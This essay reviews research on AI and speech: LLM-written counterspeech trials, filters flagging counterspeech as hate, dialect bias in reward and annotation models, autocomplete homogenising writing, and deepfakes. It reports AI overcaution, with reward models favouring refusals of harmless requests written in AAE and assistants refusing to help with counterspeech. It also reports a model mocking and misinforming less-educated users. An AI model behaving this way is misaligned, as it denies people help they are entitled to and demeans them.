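A language model could take over the unpleasant work of answering hateful posts and tailor each reply to the post. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested this on 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content. Some received a prewritten message, and others received a reply that Llama 3 had written for their post. Both kinds came in two versions, one appealing to empathy and one warning of consequences such as damage to the user's reputation. The table shows the results over the next two weeks.

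| Reply | Deleted the original post | Hateful posts afterwards | Rise in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.1 | 3.4% |
| Prewritten, empathy | 3.9% | 9.2 | 3.0% |
| Generated, empathy | 3.7% | 8.2 | 9.7% |
| Prewritten, warning | 7.7% | 8.0 | 1.9% |
| Generated, warning | 5.2% | 9.2 | 4.5% |

The prewritten warning was the only reply that clearly reduced hateful posts, by about one per user. People who received a generated appeal to empathy were less likely to delete their post than people who received no reply.

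The trial by Bär and colleagues is stronger evidence that generated replies didn't help than that they backfired. Four of the 18 main comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one, but none would survive a strict correction for the number of tests. The results conflict with those of Hangartner and colleagues, who found that empathy worked and warnings didn't. This may be because the two trials used different messages and Twitter changed owners between them, but some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

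A generated reply can also impress readers without changing the person it answers. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) measured how people perceive tailored replies, not whether those replies change what hateful users post. Bär and colleagues warn that people who say in a survey that they will behave better may not.

A trial in Poland had a more encouraging result, but it measured engagement with hateful tweets. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 LLM-generated replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. The replies reduced engagement by more than 20% on tweets with at least ten views. Like the drop in likes that Gennaro and colleagues found, this suggests replies may influence onlookers.

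Persuading people who post abuse remains difficult even with longer conversations. For *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities to invite people whose toxic comments had been removed by moderators to chat privately with an AI bot. Some of the 893 participants were placed in a control group that never chatted. Many of the others talked in good faith, and 21% reflected on their behaviour to some extent, but over the following month the chat group was no less toxic than the control group. People with a more hostile history were less likely to have a good conversation, so the bots may have mainly reached people who least needed persuading.

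An earlier Reddit experiment did find that a bot could reduce verbal aggression and that reminders of social norms worked best, according to *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (2025). Both Reddit studies examined hostile language in general, so they are weaker evidence about hate aimed at particular groups.

The models that wrote replies for Bär, Podolak and Foote date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models write better, but that may not be enough, because a prewritten warning worked at least as well as the tailored ones in the trial on X.

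### Speaking before the hate appears

The largest trial tested advertisements rather than replies. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate. Over 20 weeks, X showed some of them advertisements in which Nigerian celebrities spoke against it. This is close to what Lepoutre recommends, because it reaches people before they post and requires nothing of the people the hate targets.

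Hateful posts fell by 2.5% in the group assigned to see the videos. Fewer than half of the users in that group received one, and Jahani and colleagues estimate a drop of 5.5% among those who did. About three-quarters of the effect lasted for the next four months. But the drop was concentrated in the half of users who had started with a smaller share of hateful posts, and the other half showed no clear change.

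Total posting fell by 4.6%, so the videos may have led people to use X less instead of making them less hateful. Either change helps people who receive the abuse. Which one happened matters more for the argument that counterspeech leaves other speech alone.

### Do replies do better than removal?

All these trials compared people who received a message with people who didn't, so none shows whether answering a hateful post works better than removing it. Even after the perspective replies, 91% of senders left their xenophobic tweet up. Removal would have taken down all those tweets, although the Nextdoor trials suggest that hiding offensive content doesn't change how people behave afterwards.

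The trials also measured what senders and onlookers did, not whether members of the targeted groups posted more. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review, reports that some studies found counterspeech made targets and bystanders feel more empowered, while others found it provoked more hate. Feeling empowered could lead people to speak, but it isn't the same as speaking.

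Given the small effects in these trials, answering threats and coordinated harassment is a poor substitute for removing them. When a prejudiced remark breaks no rule, an answer may be the only response available, and even a small effect on readers is worthwhile. A platform can also do both, as in the Reddit trial, where moderators removed the comments before the bots contacted users.

### When a filter removes the answer

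People who answer hateful speech often have to repeat some of it. A reply explaining that the idea of Jewish greed comes from medieval stereotypes has to state the idea. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the longest run of words shared by counterspeech and the post it answered averaged 3.4 words.

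They then tested whether systems classified counterspeech as hate. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen's HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4, taught the distinction | 1.6% | 22.4% |

For the last row, they used the prompt to explain the difference between use and mention, give examples, and tell GPT-4 to reason step by step. False alarms fell by more than four-fifths, while the share of hate it missed rose only slightly. This tradeoff is much better than the usual one from changing a threshold, and better than what Chance and Chang got by adding a sentence about reclaimed slurs to ShieldGemma's policy.

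GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies that defended Jewish people and 9.1% of those that defended people of colour, but 1.2% of those that defended women. These mistakes could make it harder to speak up for some groups than for others. GPT-4 also flagged 29% of replies containing quotation marks and 7% of the rest. Judging by the percentages, only seven replies had quotation marks, so this is weak evidence, but replies to misinformation showed a similar gap.

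Wang and Song found that a current model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still has this problem. It wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 HateCheck sentences that quote hate to challenge it, or about 16%. Its mistakes were spread evenly across the seven groups, unlike GPT-4's. Perspective had also done badly on such quotations when Röttger and colleagues tested it. In its explanations, MiniMax labeled the hateful words as quotations but counted them as hateful anyway. If those explanations reflect how it reached its verdicts, MiniMax could distinguish quoting hate from expressing it but still treated the quotation as a violation, which a clear rule in the prompt might fix.

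Platforms' written rules often allow more speech than their filters do. Gligorić and colleagues note that TikTok's ban on retaliation exempted counterspeech that doesn't harass anyone. Facebook advised publishers on how to write counterspeech that its systems wouldn't misclassify as hate, which leaves people answering abuse to work around the filter's weaknesses.

Gligorić and colleagues warn that people could also use an exception for counterspeech to disguise hateful content or harass opponents. A user could post a page of slurs under the words "I can't believe people say this". But without an exception, a platform that relies on counterspeech may delete a reply and leave up the hateful post it responds to.

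### Help with writing an answer

Suppose a woman pastes a racist post into an assistant and asks for help answering it, but the assistant won't repeat the slur in the post. Many replies lose little without it. She can ask "What do you mean, 'even'?" without quoting anything offensive, and Lepoutre advises affirming the truth instead of repeating the falsehood. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) prompts its reply generator not to repeat the hateful message at all.

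It matters more if she wants to explain what a coded insult means or show a moderator exactly what someone wrote. If an assistant won't discuss the post at all, she has to answer it without the assistant's help.

Safety guardrails can also worsen the counterspeech an assistant does write, according to "Is Safer Better?" (2024) by Helena Bonaldi and colleagues. They studied the quality of the text, so their results don't show whether refusals lead people to give up on answering. A direct test would give people real hateful posts to answer with an assistant's help, then record what the assistant refused or softened and whether they still posted a reply.

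People who answer hateful speech may not want AI to write their replies. For a 2024 study, Jimin Mun and colleagues interviewed ten experienced counterspeakers and surveyed 342 ordinary social media users. Participants described needs that AI might meet, including training and protection from personal harm, but worried about authenticity and about losing control over what they say. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) cites research in which people hesitated to use replies written entirely by AI because they would lose their personal voice. A generated reply partly defeats the purpose when a person is replying to show that she is unafraid to speak.

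bidt's *The role of AI in counterspeech*, based on a workshop of experts in Munich, suggests that besides writing replies, AI could help people find hate speech, decide whether to respond and deal with the aftermath. For someone who gets attacked for replying, a tool that hid the attacks might be more useful than one that improved her wording.

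## Whether what a model writes can silence people or help them speak

People can make an assistant's draft their own by adopting it, but models also write a lot that no one adopts. Chatbots answer questions, describe groups of people and rate job applicants, and philosophers disagree about whether chatbots say anything when they do this.

### Does a chatbot say anything?

Most of the debate is about assertion, the speech act of stating something as true. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out the arguments for and against the view that chatbots can make assertions. One argument for it is that people rely on chatbots for information and developers train them to provide it. Another is that a falsehood bothers users in an answer but not in a story they asked for, so only the answer seems to present something as fact. Chatbots can also defend a claim, give reasons for it or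 take it back, much as a person would.

Asserting something seems to require understanding the words, being able to believe them and keeping track of what the hearer knows. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn add that something can make assertions only if losing credibility would be bad for it. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to criticism, but losing credibility would not be bad for it, and they think the same is true of a chatbot.

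Williams and Bayne propose a category in between, which they call proto-assertion. A toddler who says "zoo!" when a parent asks about her day has done something close to asserting that she went to the zoo, though she lacks some of an adult speaker's abilities. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots make proto-assertions too. That description seems sensible, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a chatbot's words.

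One answer is that chatbots speak as proxies for someone else. Philip Nickel, who first proposed this, compared them to a girl whose father sends her to buy flour. The father is responsible for what she says. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr accepts this for simple cases. For example, if a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon should apologize.

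Löhr then imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six but comes home to cold food. Amazon couldn't have predicted this error, and had warned buyers that the device would make mistakes while it learned. Speech acts such as promises and statements create duties to particular people, but here nobody seems to owe the owner anything. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. We must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or conclude that they don't really speak, and Löhr prefers the first.

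The argument for the gap is more convincing for a single mistake than for a pattern. Amazon can't predict every wrong answer about the weather, but a company can test across thousands of texts whether its model rates speakers of one dialect as less intelligent. If it does and the company sells the model anyway, the company is responsible for the pattern, even if nobody is responsible for any single sentence.

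### Text that changes how people hear each other

Generated text could help to silence someone even if chatbots can't assert anything. Langton argues that pornography helps to silence a woman without addressing her, and generated text could work in the same way. If a manager reads an AI summary that describes an employee as aggressive, and then takes her complaint about unpaid overtime as a threat, the summary has helped to silence her.

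Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, use Austin's scheme to separate what a system does from the harm that results. They classify stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as illocutionary acts:

- Stereotyping treats members of a group as alike and different from other people, and treats the trait they supposedly share as a sign of truly belonging. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine". A stereotype can also be flattering.
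- Demeaning lowers a group by marking it out as different, without making the difference a test of membership, as in "Obviously bisexuals are messed up".
- Erasing ignores real differences between people, as in the claim that bisexuality isn't real.

The harms are perlocutionary effects, meaning effects the text has on its readers, and mainly the strengthening of social hierarchies that give some groups less power. Separating these harms from the stereotyping itself gives researchers two things to measure: how often a model stereotypes people, and what its readers then think or do.

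But Corvi and colleagues also hold that a hierarchy grows stronger as soon as a model generates such a text. This makes the harm part of the definition, so nobody would have to check whether it occurred. Yet a generated insult that its only reader deletes hardly strengthens a hierarchy. To show that a text silenced someone, researchers would have to find a change in how people treated that person's words or in what the person was willing to say. Corvi and colleagues offer a theory and do not measure either change.

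### Answers that talk down to users or correct them

A model's text affects its users most directly. In an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus mocked some of the less educated users they had invented. All three models in the study also gave less accurate answers to users whose biographies described little education or weak English, as Haq and Saldías note. A real person who got such an answer might base a complaint on a false claim about the law, or might stop asking. The experiment couldn't show either effect because its users were invented.

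A model can also change the dialect of a user's writing. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, argue that a model that "corrects" African American English (AAE) into standard English reinforces the idea that AAE is broken English. They don't test this claim. What the user asked for also matters. Someone who wants a formal letter to a court may welcome the change, while someone who asked only for a spelling check has reason to object.

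Some evidence suggests that users change their own writing before a model can change it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites interview studies in which some AAE speakers said they felt like outsiders when using language technology, and switched to standard English in advance to get better results. This is an effect on people's speech, though the evidence for it is their own reports. Switching is extra work, like disguising words to get past a filter, but it doesn't cut anyone's testimony short.

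### How reward models score AAE

Mire and colleagues also looked for bias in reward models, which are programs that score possible answers as a stand-in for human raters. After a model has learned from web text, developers often use a reward model to train it further. If the reward model scores answers in AAE inaccurately, this training could make an assistant serve AAE speakers worse.

The study tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It then used a set of rules to convert every prompt and answer into African American English (AAE) and repeated the test. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE. All 17 did worse, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

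The mistakes included both favoring refusals of harmless requests and favoring answers to harmful ones. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, one reward model chose a sympathetic answer if the request was in standard English but a refusal if it was in African American English (AAE). When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, another model chose a refusal if the request was in standard English but an answer that gave the PIN away if it was in AAE. If assistants learned from such scores, AAE speakers could get both more needless refusals and less protection.

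The evidence that reward models penalize AAE itself is weaker. All 17 gave lower scores to the machine-converted AAE texts than to the standard ones. But Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. On those, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. AAE speakers had rated texts from one of the two sets of conversion rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the low scores for converted texts may reflect awkward writing. However, the human-written texts weren't answers to prompts, so they are a less realistic test of a reward model.

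All 17 reward models also favored standard English over AAE in answers to AAE prompts. This may not be a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. An assistant that understands AAE without imitating it might suit many of them better. Mire and colleagues didn't train an assistant with these reward models, so any effect on an assistant's answers, or on anyone's speech, is an inference.

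### Suggestions that change what people write

The clearest evidence that a model can change what people say comes from an autocomplete experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). Sixty people in India and 58 in the United States each wrote four short texts in English: pieces about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, then an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

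| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text, Indian writers | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Time per text, American writers | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity of Indian and American texts (1 = identical) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a program guessing the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of a program guessing the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

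The suggestions brought the two groups' writing closer together, with Indian writers moving towards American style more than Americans moved towards Indian style. The emails are the clearest evidence, since they mention no food or festivals that would reveal the writer's country. With suggestions, the program identified the country correctly 60% of the time, compared with 55% if it had always answered "India". The suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, so grammar correction doesn't explain the change.

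Some information disappeared when people wrote with suggestions. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps but ended with "a time filled with happiness and warmth". Different people wrote the two texts, so the contrast is only an illustration. The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas.

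The effect is less certain than the statistics suggest because Agarwal and colleagues treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them. There is also little evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Thirteen of the 24 Indian writers without suggestions picked an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of the 36 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

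This isn't silencing in most of the senses philosophers have defined. No reader misunderstood the writers, and they were free to ignore the suggestions and ignored most of them. Even so, suggested text made up about half of what the Indian writers submitted. A person typing quickly at work may accept a bland phrase because it is there, and her readers never learn what she would have written.

In *Pressing Matters*, Ramsoomair (2025) argues that such losses add up. When texts become more alike, readers meet less of what the philosopher José Medina calls epistemic friction, the clash between perspectives that shows people where their assumptions are wrong. Agarwal's experiment supports the claim that writing becomes more alike, but it did not test the effect on readers.

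### When a model judges someone by their dialect

Models also write about people who aren't using them. An employer might use a model to rate applicants, and a researcher might use one to label thousands of posts. If the model treats a dialect as a sign of stupidity, it could lower a speaker's credibility before anyone reads what she wrote.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. They adapted an experiment from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers' character. They gave language models tweets in African American English (AAE) or standard English and asked them to predict what the writers were like. The models associated AAE with negative traits such as being lazy or dirty, although they described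 African Americans more favourably when a prompt named the race. In another test, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a statement by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both a standard English and an AAE version. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered "yes" for the AAE version.

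| Question | Average difference for AAE | Models that differed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

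The largest gap, in professionalism, is the least troubling, because whether a tone is professional depends on convention, and many employers might indeed find AAE informal. Convention doesn't explain why writers are rated less intelligent when the same content is in AAE. The toxicity result, which comes from only 20 pairs of messages, suggests that the bias Sap and colleagues found in classifiers in 2019 hasn't disappeared. Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying documented features of the dialect, so they may contain more of those features than what people really write.

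Names had a very different effect from dialect. When Törnberg changed only the name in a biography, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. This may be because developers trained their models to avoid the discrimination that auditors most often test for. An employer who checked a hiring tool only by swapping names would therefore conclude that it slightly favours Black applicants and miss the penalty for dialect.

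Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English and standard English versions written by crowdworkers. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the two versions' ratings grew when the models saw them together, though less consistently in other versions of Llama. Seeing both is closer to how an employer compares applicants. Training a model to give both versions the same score narrowed some gaps when it rated tweets singly, but didn't reliably help when it rated them in pairs.

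Telling the models which tweet was in AAE made the gap larger. This seems to conflict with what Hofmann and colleagues found, but their prompts mentioned Black people rather than the name of the dialect. A developer may have trained a model to speak well of Black people without teaching it anything about the dialect's name.

The problem extends beyond American dialects. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), ten models chose housing-related adjectives for speakers of four varieties of English. They associated both AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. The stereotypes also differed between dialects, so the models weren't simply treating all nonstandard English as worse.

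These ratings closely resemble the prejudice in Fricker's testimonial injustice. But all these studies measured what models produced, not whether a landlord or manager then believed anyone less. A landlord or manager would pass the prejudice on only if they trusted the rating. If a company lets the model reject applications by itself, nobody reads what a rejected applicant wrote, and she is shut out even if no human is prejudiced against her.

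### Models that speak for a group

Some companies and researchers ask a model to answer as a member of a group instead of surveying people, which is cheaper and faster. Angelina Wang and colleagues tested this practice in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), comparing answers from four models with answers from 3,200 people of 16 identities. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to what outsiders imagined members would say than to what members said. The models' answers also varied less than people's.

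Both faults probably come from how models learn. Outsiders write much of the text that mentions a small group by name, since members don't usually say who they are before giving an opinion. A model trained to produce likely answers will also tend to leave out unusual ones. Chance and colleagues found that Black annotators disagreed widely about reclaimed slurs, and a model that gave "the Black view" of those slurs would hide that disagreement.

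If a city council asked a model what blind residents think of its buses, the council might never ask the residents themselves, and Fricker would count that as silencing. Wang and colleagues measured how accurately models imitate people, but not whether organizations consult real people less often because of these imitations.

### Losing concepts

A model might also affect which ideas people have for understanding their lives. In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) describes "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which models trained mostly on Western text answer questions in Western terms and present the answers as neutral. As people come to rely on these answers, concepts from other cultures fall out of use. This reverses Fricker's hermeneutical injustice, because a community loses a concept it used to have.

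Mollema's main example comes from the Akan people of Ghana, who use the word *okra* for what gives life to the body and *sunsum* for what moves a person to act. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, including "What gives life to the body?", and none of the answers mentioned the Akan concepts. Mollema accepts that ChatGPT can define such words, but a person who has never come across them has no reason to ask about them.

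Four questions to one chatbot are weak evidence. The questions were also in English and didn't mention Ghana, so an answer in terms of biology is unsurprising, and most encyclopedias would give the same one. Mollema agrees that ChatGPT shouldn't use Akan concepts by default. A better test would ask the questions in an Akan language or have the user mention living in Ghana. The erasure of a concept is still a prediction, and to show that it happens, researchers would also have to follow people over several years and see whether heavy chatbot users stop using the concepts.

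The prediction is more plausible for languages that models barely cover. Khanna and Li compare how many people speak a language with how much of it exists online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the sites that supply training data, while Icelandic has far more than you would expect for a language with about 320,000 speakers. To get a good answer, a Javanese speaker may have to use another language, which has its own ways of describing things.

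### Sexual deepfakes

In the cases so far, a model's influence on speech is mostly indirect, but generated sexual images can attack a speaker directly. In 2018, the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spoke out about the rape and murder of a girl in Kashmir. Soon afterwards, a pornographic video with Ayyub's face edited onto another woman's body spread widely online. She later wrote that she had become much more cautious about what she posted and often censored herself.

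A deepfake can silence its target even when everyone knows it is fake, because it still humiliates and threatens her. If she stops speaking, the deepfake has silenced her as a threat would. If she keeps speaking but people now treat her as a joke, they fail to recognize what she is trying to do with her words (a failure of uptake) or don't believe her (a failure of credibility). Advertisers did something similar to Linda Marchiano when they sold her memoir as erotica.

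It is harder to establish how often this happens. In a 2024 survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues found that 2.2% reported being victims of fake sexual images. The abuse therefore affects many people, but the survey doesn't show how many of them spoke less afterwards. It also wouldn't count women as victims if they avoid politics because they fear such images.

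An image model that refuses to undress a journalist therefore protects speech, and its refusal costs nobody a voice.

### Help with being heard

The same systems also help people say things they would otherwise struggle to say. In Agarwal's experiment, the suggestions that made Indian writers sound more American also let them finish 35% faster. They had to accept more suggestions than the Americans did to gain that much, and edit them more often. But saving a minute and a half on a short text is still considerable for someone who writes in English all day.

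Speed matters even more to people who can barely move. Someone who takes a minute to type a sentence often finds that the conversation has moved on. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users with ALS* (Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for people who type by looking at letters on a screen. The user enters little more than the first letters of the words, and a language model proposes full sentences. Two users with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, wrote 29% to 60% faster than with their usual methods. The sample is very small, but the system directly helped both users communicate. A user may still accept a sentence that is only close to what she meant because correcting it would take too long.

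Better writing can also persuade decision-makers. In a randomized trial with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market, Emma Wiles and colleagues found that those who received automated help with their résumés were hired 8% more often. The tool corrected and improved their writing rather than writing for them. The trial is strong evidence that such help gets people a better hearing, although it covered jobseekers in general, not only marginalized ones.

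Complaints to a regulator may be the best comparison for people without a lawyer. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than a million complaints about financial companies that consumers sent to a US government agency. Complaints that showed signs of AI writing were more likely to win some form of relief. People who think to use a chatbot may be better at pursuing a complaint, so this result alone doesn't prove that the writing helped. It does suggest that a tenant has a worse chance of getting what she asks for when an assistant refuses to help with a letter to her landlord.

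This kind of help depends on the language. Khanna and Li warn that asylum seekers may be in danger if officials rely on translation software that can't handle their languages. A bad translation can make a true account seem inconsistent, and the applicant may not know enough of the other language to notice the error.

### What readers do when they learn that AI helped

Readers may take a text less seriously once they know AI was involved. For *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Inyoung Cheong and colleagues had 1,970 people rate the same human-written news article and collected 2,520 ratings of it from language models. They varied the author's apparent race and gender, and whether a note said the author had used AI. People and models both rated the article lower with the note. Among people, the drop was about the same whatever the author's apparent race or gender. Without the note, the language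 models rated the article higher when the author seemed to be a woman or Black, but this advantage disappeared when the note was included.

The same penalty can still affect some writers more than others. A writer fluent in standard English can work without the assistant and avoid the note, but someone who writes in a second language or types with her eyes has to accept the penalty, hide the help she had, or write less.

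Some writers are penalized for using AI when they haven't used it. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-writing detectors on 91 essays that foreign students had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use simple wording. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the foreign students' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. A teacher who relied on such a detector would have been more likely to accuse students who wrote without help than students who had ChatGPT revise their essays.
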